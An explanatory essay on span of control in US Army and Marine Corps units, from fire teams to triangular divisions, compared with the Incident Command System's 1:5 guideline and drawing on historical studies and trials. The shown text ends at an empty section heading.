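# Span of Control in Military Command and the Incident Command System

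## What span of control means and what a narrow span costs

Span of control is the number of people or units that report directly to one leader. A general who commands four brigades has a span of four, even if 15,000 soldiers serve in them. Span can also be written as a ratio, with 1:5 meaning one leader and five led. Most leaders in armies and emergency services direct between two and seven others, while the presidents of large companies commonly direct eight or more.

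A direct report is a person who takes orders straight from a leader. An echelon is one level in the chain of command, such as company, battalion or brigade. Colonel Hubert Foster of the Royal Engineers described how the chain works in *Organization* (1911), a book on how armies form for war. A commander cannot deal in person with everyone under him, so he gives orders to a few subordinate commanders. Each of them adds the detail that suits his own command and passes the orders on, until they reach every individual. Unity of command is the rule that everyone below the top leader answers to exactly one boss. This makes the organization a tree, so its spans largely determine how many levels it needs.

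The table below gives the spans in US Army infantry, from the fire team (the smallest led group) to the division, which usually has 10,000 or more soldiers. The last column compares them with the Incident Command System (ICS), which US emergency services use to organize people at fires, floods and other incidents. ICS sets a range of three to seven subordinates per supervisor, with five as the norm, though *NIMS Management Characteristic*, a training text from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), treats 1:5 as a guideline that shifts with the task, the hazards and the distances between people.

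| Leader of | Who reports, by the usual count | Span | Against the ICS range of 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire team | Soldiers | 3 | Inside |
| Squad | Fire teams | 2 | Below |
| Platoon | Three rifle squads, one weapons squad | 4 | Inside |
| Company | Rifle platoons | 3 | Inside |
| Battalion | Maneuver companies | 3 to 5 | Inside |
| Brigade | Maneuver battalions | 2 to 5 | Inside, except at 2 |
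| Army division | Brigades | 2 to 5 | Inside, except at 2 |

The figures up to company level come from *1st platoon*, an unofficial web page that restates Army doctrine. Those from battalion upward come from Hoover (2012), *More Tooth, Less Skull*, a monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, and may be out of date. The Army has since begun to form mobile brigades, which even the June 2025 edition of its platoon manual omits, according to Battle Order's *ATP 3-21.8 Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*.

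### Who counts as a report

From battalion upward, the table counts only maneuver units, which move and fight, and leaves out units that support them with artillery, supply or signals. The Army usually counts this way, but its own definition is broader. Its 2003 manual on mission command, which Hoover cites, defined span of control as the number of subordinates "or activities" under a single commander. By that definition, a battalion commander with four rifle companies would also count a headquarters company, and perhaps some engineers on loan and the heads of the staff sections.

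The span can double depending on which subordinates are counted. In a chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937), edited by Gulick and Urwick, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas gave the example of a British infantry division in the First World War. Six subordinates reported directly to its commanding general, but only three of them led infantry brigades. People can therefore cite the division as evidence that armies keep to three or that six is workable. In a nine-soldier squad, the span depends on how the leader gives orders. It is two if his orders go through the two team leaders, and eight if he shouts to everyone.

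Much of the disagreement about the right number comes from counting different kinds of subordinates. Business writers have long pointed to companies as proof that the military figures are too low. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, a paper for the Army War College, reports a 1951 American Management Association survey of 141 company presidents, in which the median president had between eight and nine executives reporting to him. But most of the executives who report to a president head functions, and they resemble a general's staff heads more than his brigade commanders. Eight or nine is modestly more than the British general's six, but about three times the number of his brigades.

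Some of the people who take up a commander's time do not report to him. *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon* (Ford, Mullen and Christ, 1998) drew on interviews with 55 Army officers about what makes command harder or easier. One of the seven factors it worked from was outside organizations, such as mayors' offices, relief charities and allied headquarters. A commander with three units at a hurricane may well be busier than one with five units on an exercise, and comparing their spans alone would not show this.

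### Hamilton's rule

Military writers had put numbers on the span long before anyone studied it. Hoover repeats Napoleon's remark that one man could command at most five separate bodies in a theatre of war, and a warning from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz about armies with more than ten parts. Later writers on management took up the version that the British general Sir Ian Hamilton gave in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921). The span was a side matter in that book. A reviewer in The Spectator (1921) took its main theme to be discipline, and the belief that a small army of high quality would beat a large one.

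Graicunas reprinted the passage at length. Hamilton wrote that an ordinary mind "finds its effective scope in handling from three to six other brains". He arrived at this range by imagining a man who divides all his work among branch heads and delegates properly. With two experienced heads, he would have too little to do, because they would seldom need to refer anything to him. Three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. As a warning against going beyond six, Hamilton described a politician who took over munitions for a time and gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself. He nearly died of overwork and delayed everyone else's work.

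The second half of the rule is that groups should tend toward three near the top of the hierarchy and toward six near the bottom, since a group can be larger when each member carries less responsibility. Hamilton did not explain why responsibility has this effect in the passage that Graicunas reprinted, but Graicunas offered an explanation. Senior subordinates run large departments with considerable freedom, and their decisions often affect one another, so their chief has to attend to the dealings between them as well as to each man. A worker at the bottom has an assigned task and may hardly need to speak to his neighbors.

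Rogers traces Hamilton's rule to the history of military organizations and Hamilton's own career, and the passage contains no trials or data. The rule also describes office work, measuring a supervisor's load against the length of the working day. It could still be right. Napoleon's figure of five falls within Hamilton's range, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because both men drew on a common military tradition. The steady narrowing of spans toward the top is harder to find in practice. From the lowest level up, the spans in US infantry are three, two, four, three, and then two to five.

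Ten years earlier, Foster had given a better reason for the lower limit than idleness. If a formation has two units and its commander detaches one, he is left commanding a single unit that already has a commander, and he can do little there except interfere. With three or more, he can detach one and still have a command of his own. Foster therefore wanted at least three units in every formation. He thought the German army had picked the worst possible number, since its corps had two divisions and its divisions had two brigades.

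### What a narrow span costs

By the middle of the twentieth century, a small span of control had become orthodoxy. Herbert Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) listed it among four accepted principles of administration and criticized all four. The drawback of a small span is that when each leader directs fewer people, the organization needs more leaders and more levels of command.

Take an organization with 4,096 people at the bottom, in which every leader has the same span *s*. Because of unity of command, everyone except the top leader is the direct report of exactly one person. The number of direct reports is therefore the number of leaders times *s*, and it is also the number of leaders plus 4,096, minus one for the person at the top. Setting the two equal gives

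leaders = (4,096 − 1) / (*s* − 1)

The number of levels is the number of times one must multiply *s* by itself to reach 4,096.

| Span | Levels of leaders | Leaders | Leaders as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 6.2% |

Widening the span from four to eight frees 780 people from leading, and widening it again to sixteen frees only 312 more. In an army, a narrow span takes up more people than the count of leaders suggests, because from battalion upward each leader has a headquarters, and a US headquarters company typically holds 80 to 110 people. Hoover objected that soldiers who staff a headquarters are not available to fight, and he wanted the Army to add another line company to each maneuver battalion under its existing headquarters.

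More levels also slow orders down. With a span of four, an order from the top passes through five intermediate leaders before reaching the people who carry it out. With a span of eight it passes through three, and with sixteen through two. If each intermediate leader needs an hour to work out his part and issue his own order, the delays are five, three and two hours, and they double when a report has to reach the top before the order can come down. Messages also lose content as they are relayed, and Rogers lists fewer omissions and misinterpretations among the advantages of a flat structure. If every relay kept 95 percent of a message intact, about 77 percent would survive five relays and 90 percent would survive two.

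This assumes that a leader can brief all his subordinates at once. If he has to brief them one at a time, at ten minutes each, and planning time is negligible, the result reverses. The last person at the lowest level hears the order after four hours with a span of four and after eight hours with a span of sixteen, because each leader in the flatter organization has more people to brief. Whether extra levels slow an organization down therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from planning and how much from briefing.

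A wide span has advantages besides speed. Ford and colleagues mention that more subordinate units give a commander more sources of information and more resources for a mission. Rogers adds that a boss with too many subordinates to supervise closely must delegate, which trains them for higher posts, but he also notes that a flat structure has fewer channels for lateral communication. Lyndall Urwick, a British management writer who worked with Graicunas, accepted that flattening saved overhead and gave subordinates more initiative. Nickols (2011) recounts in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* that Urwick thought the confusion and indecision caused by too broad a span often outweighed these gains.

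An organization also cannot get the span it wants just by ordering it. According to Rogers, the retailer Sears, Roebuck favored wide spans, but some of its store managers had added a layer of intermediate supervisors anyway. The company had them trade stores with managers who delegated freely, hoping that both sets of stores would end up with wide spans. The managers who delegated freely removed the supervisors from their new stores, but the others reorganized theirs to add the extra layer again.

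Writers who favor a limit give several reasons for it. Graicunas argued that most people can hold no more than six digits in mind at once, and that the same limit applies to other mental work, including a leader's. Clausewitz worried that orders would not travel quickly and exactly enough through an army of more than ten parts. Others argue that subordinates need instruction and personal contact with their chief, which take more of his time when they are inexperienced. The last reason is that subordinates' tasks can depend on one another. Urwick's limit of five, or at most six, applied only to subordinates "whose work interlocks". Graicunas tried to measure this by counting every relationship a chief might have to keep in view. He included the chief's dealings with each subordinate alone and with each possible group of them, as well as the subordinates' dealings with one another. By his fullest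 count, two subordinates produce six such relationships, four produce 44, and five produce 100.

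## How many soldiers one leader can direct under fire

The relationships Graicunas counted matter less in a firefight than in an office. A squad leader's more basic difficulty is that his soldiers have to hear or see him before they can obey him. Over the past century, US squads have had between eight and fifteen members. According to *Development of the Squad* (Hashim, 2000), a history written for the Marine Corps, the leader has to start his soldiers' fire, correct it onto the target, shift some or all of it to a new target, and regulate or stop it. Each time, he has to give the order by voice or hand signal and then look to see whether they have carried it out.

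Under fire, noise drowns out a leader's voice, and cover hides him and his soldiers from each other. Distance weakens voice and signals, and modern weapons force soldiers apart. Musketeers stood shoulder to shoulder, where officers could watch them. After rifles came into use in the mid-nineteenth century, soldiers in close ranks were easy targets, so they had to spread out and take cover. *Organization and Equipment of the Infantry Rifle Squad* (Ney, 1965) quotes an American Civil War drill book in which Brigadier General Silas Casey set five paces between skirmishers on open ground and told them never to lose sight of each other. At that spacing, a line of nine soldiers is 40 paces long and a line of thirteen is 60. A bigger squad therefore gives its leader more people to direct and puts some of them farther away.

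A leader can appoint an assistant to direct the soldiers he cannot reach. However, Hashim points out that the leader then has to exchange information with the assistant as well as with the soldiers he still directs himself, and he loses some direct control over the rest.

Casualties, however, favor larger squads, because a squad has to be able to lose people and go on fighting. Hashim reports that infantry squads have historically lost about 30 percent of their strength. At that rate, a squad of eight shrinks to five or six. The US Army fought the First World War with squads of about eight and concluded that they could not absorb their losses, so it entered the Second World War with squads of twelve.

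*Rifle Squad*, a chapter of the Army's wartime field manual, gives the squad a sergeant as leader, a corporal as his assistant, a team of three with an automatic rifle, and seven riflemen, two of whom were scouts. The leader was to go forward with the scouts until they found the enemy, signal the automatic rifle team to open fire, then join the other five riflemen and lead them in the assault. Hashim writes that in practice, enemy fire often pinned the leader down beside the scouts, and he could not get back to the men he was supposed to lead. The leader also found the whole squad hard to control. Although the squad was large, the assault depended on five riflemen, so two or three casualties among them could cripple it.

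### The 1946 Infantry Conference

After the war, the Army brought combat veterans to Fort Benning, Georgia, to review what they had learned. Karcher (2002), in *Enhancing Combat Effectiveness*, a thesis for the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes how a committee of thirty to forty officers under Major General James Gavin considered the squad's size. The Army defined a squad as having only as many men as a leader could direct easily in the field. The committee took this to mean direction by voice or hand signals, and concluded that "one man, under favorable conditions, can control no more than eight men".

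This gave a squad of nine, which won the vote 15 to 12. The minority wanted squads of seven, grouped in pairs under an extra headquarters called a section, so that one squad could shoot while the other moved. Their plan would have added twelve men to each platoon. Both sides agreed that twelve men were too many for one leader, but disagreed about whether to add a level of command below the platoon.

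The committee ran no trials and based the limit of eight on the memories of experienced officers. The limit probably also reflected the abilities of the leaders those officers had known. A major and two captains testified that most wartime squad leaders, particularly the replacements, lacked the training to have one part of a squad fire while another moved. Better-trained sergeants might have managed more men. The Army may also have had other reasons to cut the squad. Ney describes the removal of the ammunition bearer, one of the three men cut, as mainly an economy measure.

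The nine-man squad fought well in Korea, and Long (2015), in *Organising Infantry Part 2*, takes this as proof that the conference was right. However, the committee had added an assistant squad leader to its design, and Karcher thinks he probably helped with control. The squad's performance therefore shows that a leader and an assistant could together handle seven other men, but it is little evidence of how well one leader could have handled eight alone.

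### Three exercises with different answers

Between 1953 and 1955, Army units tried squads of several sizes. In Operation Falcon, the 18th Airborne Corps tested a squad of eleven. The corps reported that the squad's leader could control the other ten soldiers, but observers from the Infantry School at Fort Benning did not believe it.

In Exercise Follow Me, the 3rd Infantry Division tried a squad of seven, partly to see whether a smaller squad would be easier to lead, and found that it was not. Karcher explains that control suffered because the squad had no assistant leader. In Hashim's account it did have one, but the squad had so few weapons that he was too busy firing his own to help. Either way, a leader with six men under him could get less help than a leader with eight, and the smaller span did not make up for that.

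In Exercise Sagebrush, the same division decided that nine men were too many for one leader and too few to split up. Its officers recommended a squad of twelve, in which the leader would take two three-man teams forward while an assistant directed a four-man team providing covering fire. Hashim does not regard this as a scientific test, and none of the three exercises had much effect on the Army's squad.

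### The 1956 experiment

The most careful attempt to measure a leader's limit followed in 1956, when the Continental Army Command ordered *A Research Study of Infantry Rifle Squad TOE*, usually called ASIRS. (A TOE is an Army table of a unit's people and equipment.) Dean Havron and colleagues, who carried out the study, worked with what they called a "basic brick", a group that one person controls without leaders in between.

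Karcher describes the design more fully. The bricks had four to eight soldiers including the leader, so each leader directed three to seven others. The researchers also varied the weapons, from all rifles to half rifles and half Browning Automatic Rifles (BARs). Of the ten organizations they compared, only one had leaders at two levels. It was a squad of eleven with two five-man teams, and the researchers included it at the command's request.

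On open ground, the researchers found no difference in control between group sizes, so a leader with seven soldiers did as well as a leader with three. In close terrain, or when the tactical task was harder, control fell sharply once a leader had more than five soldiers. The researchers recommended a maximum of five soldiers per leader.

Their weapons trials gave them a reason to want more people than that. Groups with only rifles shot most accurately but could not produce enough fire. Groups in which a third to a half of the soldiers had automatic weapons hit the most targets, but they needed a lot of ammunition and had too few riflemen left to clear enemy positions at the end of an assault. The researchers limited automatic weapons to one for every three soldiers and wanted these weapons to work in pairs. They judged that a squad of five or six was easy to control but too small to have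 the effect they wanted in battle. Two such groups under one squad leader would be large enough, and each would still be small enough for its own leader to control. They therefore recommended the squad of eleven.

Hashim describes the experiment differently, with groups of up to ten working under a single leader. He reports that the researchers did not expect their findings on leadership to generalize. He agrees that they gave 1:5 as the best ratio and thought one man could command seven without difficulty on open ground in daylight.

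If Karcher is right about the design, seven was the largest number of followers anyone tried, and the limit on open ground could be higher. If some leaders had nine followers, as Hashim's account implies, seven may be close to the real limit. Neither account explains how the researchers scored control or how large the sharp fall was. The experiment therefore supports the claim that control gets worse above five in difficult conditions, but these accounts don't show how much worse.

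Hashim found the result unhelpful because a squad cannot change its size whenever the terrain changes, but an army can choose the size that works in the hardest conditions its squads regularly meet. The experiment is also consistent with the 1946 conference. The officers at Fort Benning gave eight as the most a leader could control in favorable conditions, and ASIRS found a lower limit in unfavorable ones.

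Late in 1956 the Army adopted the eleven-man squad as part of a wider reorganization of its divisions. Karcher credits ASIRS with the change. Hashim thinks the decision came too soon after the report to have resulted from it, and points instead to two generals who had been campaigning for fire teams, S. L. A. Marshall and J. C. Fry. The order of events gives him some support, since the command had asked for the eleven-man squad before the trials. In July 1956 the command's former chief of infantry, Major General Armistead Mead, also published an article favoring the design, which Ney quotes. The Army may well have been leaning toward it already. This is no reason to doubt the 1:5 limit, which the researchers found by comparing groups without teams.

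### How fire teams work

The new squad had a leader and two fire teams, each with a team leader, an automatic rifleman and three riflemen. The squad leader gave orders to two people instead of ten, and each team leader directed four, one fewer than the ASIRS limit. Mead listed this among the advantages of the design, writing that the squad leader's span of control "is not taxed".

Team leaders do not need to give many orders. Ney quotes the Army's 1959 manual, which described them as "fighter leaders" who start the action the squad leader has ordered and set an example for the rest of the team. A soldier who can see his team leader can move when the leader moves and shoot where the leader shoots. This works only if the team stays close together, which is easier for a small team than a large one.

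Teams also let a squad carry out fire and maneuver on its own. One team shoots to pin the enemy while the other moves forward, and then they trade roles. This requires an automatic weapon in each team, which became possible when the Army gave its squads a second BAR during the Korean War. Under the 1946 doctrine, fire and maneuver took two squads, so the lowest leader who could direct it was the lieutenant commanding the platoon.

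Marshall also wanted team leaders because he thought more men would fire if a leader were close enough to urge them on. He claimed that even in the best companies of the Second World War, only about one man in four had used his weapon. On this view, a small team is useful because soldiers under fire need encouragement even when they have heard their orders. The idea is plausible, but Marshall's figures are poor evidence for it because, as Hashim notes, later researchers found them to be false.

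### Whether the teams survive casualties

The 1946 conference considered fire teams and rejected them, and Long agrees with its reasons. A team of four cannot lose many people and remain useful, so after a few casualties the leader has to merge the squad's teams or give them up in the middle of a fight. Long would prefer a single group of about nine under a leader and an assistant, with the assistant taking charge of a temporary team when one was needed.

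In a 1961 study in California called *Optimum Composition of the Rifle Squad and Platoon* (OCRSP), the Army tested squads of eight to eleven soldiers, with and without fire teams, against live opponents. Karcher reports that the squads without teams failed so badly in the first round that the evaluators had to form another squad, with teams, to replace them. In the failed squads, the leader had to direct some soldiers himself while controlling a separate group through his assistant. Leaders who had two team leaders could concentrate on decisions, and they also defended better. Without teams, most squad leaders strung their soldiers out in a line, but with teams they placed them in depth, so that each team could cover the other.

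The evaluators recommended keeping the squad of eleven and giving each team a machine gun. Karcher reads this as a strong endorsement of fire teams, while Hashim calls the report fence-sitting. Hashim says the evaluators thought the ideal squad had one machine gun, a leader, an assistant and no permanent teams, and may have recommended the existing squad because Army doctrine already favored it. He says they worried about casualties because they thought a squad needed at least ten members to keep its teams working, so a squad of eleven could lose only one. Karcher puts the threshold at seven or eight, so the squad could lose three or four.

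The machine guns made the problem worse. When a gunner was hit, leaders tended to replace him with a rifleman to avoid losing the gun. The squad kept its firepower but steadily ran out of riflemen for the assault.

Between 1966 and 1972 the Army ran a still larger program, the Infantry Rifle Unit Study (IRUS). To keep preconceptions out of the results, its researchers called the group under test a "basic infantry element" instead of a "squad" or "fire team". In the trials, one man could easily control from five to ten others, depending on the mission, the terrain and the leader. Once the researchers allowed for those differences, leaders found six or fewer men easier to control than a larger number, and problems built up beyond eight.

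The researchers also compared full-strength squads of thirteen, eleven and ten soldiers, each with two fire teams. All three sizes did well in exercises and computer simulations. The researchers ruled out thirteen because it would take too many people, and chose eleven because it could take more losses than ten. But the warning about casualties proved right in Vietnam, where, according to Hashim, squads always gave up their fire teams once they had fewer than nine members.

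Long argues that IRUS confirmed the findings of 1946. He has a good case on the number of soldiers one person can control, since the limit of eight appeared again. His case against fire teams is weaker. Squads without fire teams performed poorly in 1961, by Karcher's account. In a later survey of officers and sergeants, many of them Vietnam veterans, about three quarters were satisfied with the fire team organization.

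The disagreement also matters less than it seems, because casualties reduce the number of people to control. A squad of nine that loses 30 percent has about six left, which is too few for two useful teams. But the leader then has only five others to direct, the most that ASIRS recommended for one person. Fire teams are most useful when the squad is at or near full strength. By the time it has lost too many people to keep them, the leader can usually direct the survivors himself.

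### Squad sizes since then

The table below applies the same 30 percent loss to the main US squads. The spans assume that a squad leader who has team leaders gives orders through them.

| Squad | Size | Permanent fire teams | Leader's span | Left after losing 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, Second World War | 12 | None | 11 | 8 |
| Army, 1947 | 9 | None | 8 | 6 |
| Army, 1956 | 11 | Two of 5 | 2 | 8 |
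| Army, mid-1960s | 10 | One of 5, one of 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Army, 1970s | 11 | Two of 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Army, since the 1980s | 9 | Two of 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Marine Corps, 1944 | 13 | Three of 4 | 3 | 9 |

The wartime squad had working groups of scouts, gunners and riflemen, but its leader had only one assistant to help him run them.

The Army's later cuts had little to do with how many soldiers a leader could control. In the 1960s it dropped one rifleman per squad when it needed people to expand from fourteen divisions to sixteen. In the 1980s it went back to nine soldiers per squad, and Hashim stresses that this decision was not based on any test. The Army wanted soldiers for its new light infantry divisions, and its new armored carrier, the Bradley, could hold only nine. Three of those nine were the vehicle's crew, so at first only six soldiers got out to fight.

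When the Army returned to a squad of nine, it combined the small size favored in 1946 with fire teams, which the 1946 committee had thought unsuitable for a squad that small. An Army study in the 1990s concluded that nine soldiers were too few for two teams, according to The Firearm Blog's *US Army Considering Squad Size Change* (2020). The study recommended either raising the squad to eleven or treating the whole squad as one large fire team, but the Army did neither at the time. Vehicles also continued to influence squad size. A RAND study for the Army (2013) described the Army's wish for a fighting vehicle that could carry a full squad of nine. The prospect of such a vehicle was in doubt again after the Army cancelled its Future Combat System.

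Overt Defense's *US Army Considering Squad Size Change* (2020) reported that the squad still had nine soldiers in two teams when the Army began another review that year. The National Interest's *Will the Size of U.S. Army Infantry Squads Change?* (2021) named drones and better communications among the things that could change that number. A radio lets a leader speak to soldiers out of earshot, and Hashim expected squad radios to ease the problem of control. A drone can show him ground he could not otherwise see, but if a squad member has to fly it, the squad has one fewer rifle while it is in the air. The machine guns in the 1961 trials reduced the number of riflemen in much the same way. A squad with drones might therefore need more people, even if each were easier to direct.

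### The Marine Corps squad

The Marine Corps reached a different answer during the Second World War and kept it for over seventy years. It began the war with squads of nine and soon moved to squads of twelve, which could split into two groups of six. It then tried three larger designs at Camp Pendleton, California: a squad of thirteen with two Browning Automatic Rifles (BARs), a squad with four groups of three, and a squad with three groups of four. The groups of four were easier to control and stood up better to casualties, so in March 1944 the Marines adopted a squad of thirteen with three fire teams, each built around a BAR.

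The squad leader and each team leader in this squad have a span of three. The Marines needed the extra people because they lost many men in landings on Pacific islands, and the small teams because Marines in thick jungle could not see or hear a distant leader. Hashim adds that one man could not have controlled the other twelve even in the open. The officers at Fort Benning in 1946 knew about this squad and dismissed it as a fad of the Pacific war that a peacetime army could not afford to man.

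Some Marine officers have also thought a thirteen-member squad too large. Major Robert Work argued for eleven in 1990 because Marine squads in combat had usually had between nine and eleven members. But those losses can also support starting with thirteen, since a Marine squad that loses four people can still form two teams of four under its leader, the same as an Army squad at full strength.

*How chimpanzee research can help decide the best size for your squad* (Army Times, September 2020) reported that the Marine Corps had recently increased its squads from thirteen to fifteen, although two months later The Firearm Blog still described the squad of fifteen as an experiment. The Army Times article also reported that Army mathematicians had found support for an idea from anthropology that groups work best at certain sizes, including five and fifteen. On this theory, a squad of fifteen would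 be better controlled than a squad of seven. That is hard to reconcile with ASIRS and IRUS if it means control by one person. Fifteen people may communicate well as a group, but under fire they would still need team leaders.

### The platoon

A platoon leader usually has too many soldiers, over too much ground, to direct each one, so his span is the number of squads and weapons teams he directs. American platoons in the First World War could have up to seven squads of six to eight men. Long writes that the lieutenant was expected to group these into two half platoons, which cut his span from seven to two but added a level of command. Hashim quotes drill regulations from 1919 under which squad leaders were to lead on their own initiative and support one another when this control failed.

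By 1940 the platoon had three rifle squads and a separate squad of automatic riflemen. After the war a weapons squad replaced the automatic riflemen, at first with one machine gun and one anti-tank rocket launcher. The 1959 platoon had three rifle squads of eleven soldiers and a weapons squad, also of eleven, with two machine-gun teams and two rocket teams. The platoon leader directed four squad leaders, the weapons squad leader directed four teams, and each rifle squad leader directed only two.

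British infantry tried dividing the platoon differently in 1943. Major Lionel Wigram, whose letter Long cites in his case against fire teams, described a platoon of 22 in which the commander led all the riflemen himself, his sergeant ran three light machine guns, and a small mortar team followed behind. Grouping soldiers by weapon gave the commander few leaders to direct but a larger group of riflemen to control in person.

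An American platoon leader can also change the spans of control in his platoon by attaching weapons teams to the rifle squads. Of the officers and sergeants surveyed about Vietnam, 85 percent wanted a machine gun attached directly to the rifle squad. A squad leader who receives one has a gun team to direct as well as his two fire teams. If the platoon leader attaches all his weapons teams to squads, he commands only the three squads. The squad leaders, who are closer to the enemy and already have soldiers to control, then take on some of the work of directing the weapons.

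## Why the US Army went from four regiments to three

The limits found in the squad trials do not carry over to an army division, because a general does not have to make himself heard by his soldiers. In 1939 the US Army cut its infantry division from four regiments to three. This slightly widened the commanding general's span of control, though people often describe it as a narrowing. He had previously directed the regiments through two brigades, and when the Army abolished the brigades, he directed the three regiments himself.

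### The square division

The National Defense Act of 1916 gave a US division three brigades of three regiments each. In July 1917, three months after entering the First World War, the Army changed this to two brigades of two regiments each, which became known as the square division. Ney (1969), in *Evolution of the U.S. Army Division 1939-1968*, traces the change to what American officers had seen of trench warfare in France. Attacks on trenches killed so many men that a division had to be able to lose thousands and keep going. It also had to attack in depth, with fresh troops close behind the first wave. By the end of the war, a division trying to break through might put nine of its twelve infantry battalions on a front of about two miles, three abreast and three deep.

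According to the Combat Studies Institute's *Sixty Years of Reorganizing for Combat* (1999), a history written for the Army, the square division had the power and endurance for this kind of fighting but was hard to maneuver and supply. Its poor maneuverability mattered less on a front where neither side had much room to move.

General John J. Pershing, who commanded the American forces in France, fixed the division at 28,061 officers and men. British, French and German divisions had about 12,000 combatants, which European officers thought was the most that one general and his staff could handle. That limit applied to the number of soldiers rather than to span of control. Pershing's division commander had more than twice as many soldiers as a European one but directed only two infantry brigades, while the British general in Graicunas's example directed three. *Evolution and Endurance* (Kedzior,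 2000), a RAND history of the division, lists a more reasonable span of control as one benefit of having fewer and larger regiments.

Major General Hugh Scott, the Army's Chief of Staff, first leaned toward a square division of about 13,000 men, which would have been easier to move in and out of the trenches. Pershing wanted a larger division for long battles.

Large divisions probably also suited an army short of trained officers, because every division needs a commander and a staff. A million soldiers make about 36 divisions of Pershing's size or 83 of the European size. The Army had no permanent divisions before June 1917, and few of its officers had commanded a division or served on its staff. When it assembled an experimental one in Texas in 1911, it needed almost ninety days to gather fewer than 13,000 troops.

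### From two brigades to three regiments

After the war Pershing wanted a smaller division because the Army expected its next war to be in North America. He thought a division should be able to deploy from one road in a few hours and assemble by one railroad line within a day, which meant at most 20,000 men. He proposed three infantry regiments. Two boards of officers preferred to keep four, and Kedzior notes that one of them was partly concerned about losing the brigade commands, which were posts for brigadier generals. In 1920 the Army approved a square division of 19,385 men.

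The idea of three regiments returned in 1929, after an Army report that European countries were building faster-moving forces. Budget cuts during the Depression stopped the plan. In 1936 a Modernization Board under a new Chief of Staff, General Malin Craig, proposed a division of 13,512 men with three regiments and no brigades. His successor, General George C. Marshall, approved a version of this "triangular" division in September 1939, just after war broke out in Europe. The division had about 15,500 men by 1942.

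| | Square division, 1918 | Triangular division, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and men | 28,061 | 15,245 |
| Infantry units directly under the general | 2 brigades | 3 regiments |
| Infantry regiments | 4 | 3 |
| Infantry battalions | 12 | 9 |
| Levels between the general and a battalion commander | 2 | 1 |
| Infantry headquarters at those levels | 6 | 3 |

The general's span also widened if support units count. Going by the units Kedzior lists, about eight reported to the commander of a square division, including the artillery, engineers, signals and supply trains. About eleven reported to the commander of a triangular division.

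Spans of control did narrow at lower levels, but mostly in the 1920s, while the division was still square. The Army cut rifle companies from four platoons to three, and battalions from four rifle companies to three. But a machine-gun company replaced the fourth rifle company, so the battalion commander still directed four companies.

### How three units work in battle

A commander who sends all his units into action has no reserve if the plan goes wrong. The commander of a square division could hold back one of his two brigades, but that left half his infantry idle. He could instead take one regiment from a brigade, leaving its commander with a single regiment, the situation Foster had warned about. With three regiments directly under him, the general could send two into action and keep a third of his infantry in reserve without breaking up anyone's command.

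The general could also give each regiment a different job. One would attack from the front to fix the enemy in place, another would move around a flank, and the third would wait in reserve. He could send the reserve to help whichever attack was succeeding, or to stop a counterattack. This is a squad's fire and maneuver on a larger scale, with a reserve added. A general with only two units could fix and flank the enemy, but he would have no reserve.

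American regiments already fought in a similar way in the First World War. Ney describes attacks in which two of a regiment's three battalions might form the first wave while the third followed in support. The triangular division applied the same pattern to its three regiments and organized its artillery to match. Three of its four artillery battalions normally supported one infantry regiment each, and the fourth stayed under the general's control.

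The argument gives a good reason to have at least three units, but not to have only three. A general with four regiments directly under him could do everything described above and have one left over. Any argument against a fourth has to rest on the people and transport it needs, or on the difficulty of directing it.

### The reasons for the change

Most of the planners' aims had little to do with how many people one general could direct. The Combat Studies Institute lists mobility and flexibility among the most important. A triangular division took up less road and could deploy from its marching columns faster. It had a convenient but not excessive reserve, and because divisions were smaller, a higher commander could hold a whole division in reserve. The Army also wanted to use trucks and new weapons.

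Only the argument about reserves favors three units in particular. Road space and deployment speed are reasons for a smaller division, however many regiments it has. A smaller division also needs fewer trucks, which mattered because the army could not afford to motorize all its divisions. The square division had grown to about 22,000 men by the 1930s, and the 1936 design cut that by nearly two fifths. But the square division of 1920 had already met Pershing's limit of 20,000 men with four regiments.

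Removing the brigades sped up orders, which now passed through one headquarters between the general and his battalions instead of two. It also saved people, since three infantry headquarters between division and battalion now did the work of six. But the general had to coordinate three regiments himself, whereas before he had left each pair of regiments to a brigadier.

The Combat Studies Institute lists span of control among the things the planners worked out, along with the number of staff levels, the mix of infantry and artillery, and the role of the engineers. The planners' choice shows that they thought a general could manage one more infantry unit than before, but not that they thought three was the most he could manage.

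### The Texas tests

The Army tried out the design in Texas between September and November 1937, with a provisional division drawn largely from the 2nd Infantry Division. Brigadier General Lesley McNair, the provisional division's chief of staff, planned the exercises. They began with small units and ended with the whole division attacking, defending, moving around flanks, pursuing, and fighting at night. Long advances tested how far motorized troops could travel in a day. The War Department also wanted to assess the division's firepower, command, and staff work, and to learn how wide a front it could cover and how long it could keep fighting.

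Ney reports that the division had no light mortars or light machine guns, and that only one regiment had its full issue of the new M1 rifle. McNair wrote most of the report himself, and Marshall worried that the committee handling the results would look stacked in favor of a smaller division. The report did acknowledge the weaknesses that critics had found. It recommended cutting the division to 10,275 men, fewer than the War Department would accept.

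Most officers accepted three regiments and argued about what should go into them. The Chief of Infantry wanted four platoons in each company and a fourth rifle company in each battalion, which would have widened the spans of control below the regiment. Some senior officers thought the artillery regiment was too large to control. The War Department made it smaller, although no such problem had appeared in the test.

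The dispute that most directly affected the division commander's span of control was about supply. The 1936 plan put all the supply and maintenance units under a brigadier general, so that they would not each report to the division commander. Ney thinks the post was created partly to give a displaced brigade commander a job. After the 1937 test, McNair and his commander recommended abolishing it. Major General George Lynch, by then Chief of Infantry, also objected, arguing that moving the supply trains was a tactical decision the division commander should make himself. The post would have reduced the number of people reporting to the commander, but it would also have put another officer between him and that decision. Lynch preferred to move supply out of the division and into the corps, the next level up.

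The second test ran from February to August 1939. Major General Walter Krueger, who commanded the division, and Major General Herbert Brees, who directed the test, disagreed mainly about how many of the division's troops should have motor transport. Krueger also thought the division could fight on its own for only 48 hours at its peacetime strength of 7,970.

According to the Combat Studies Institute's description, both tests used a division with three regiments. They could show whether a general was able to run such a division, and they exposed faults in its equipment and supply. But without trials of two or four regiments under the same general, there was no way to tell whether three was the best number.

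### Streamlining and pooling

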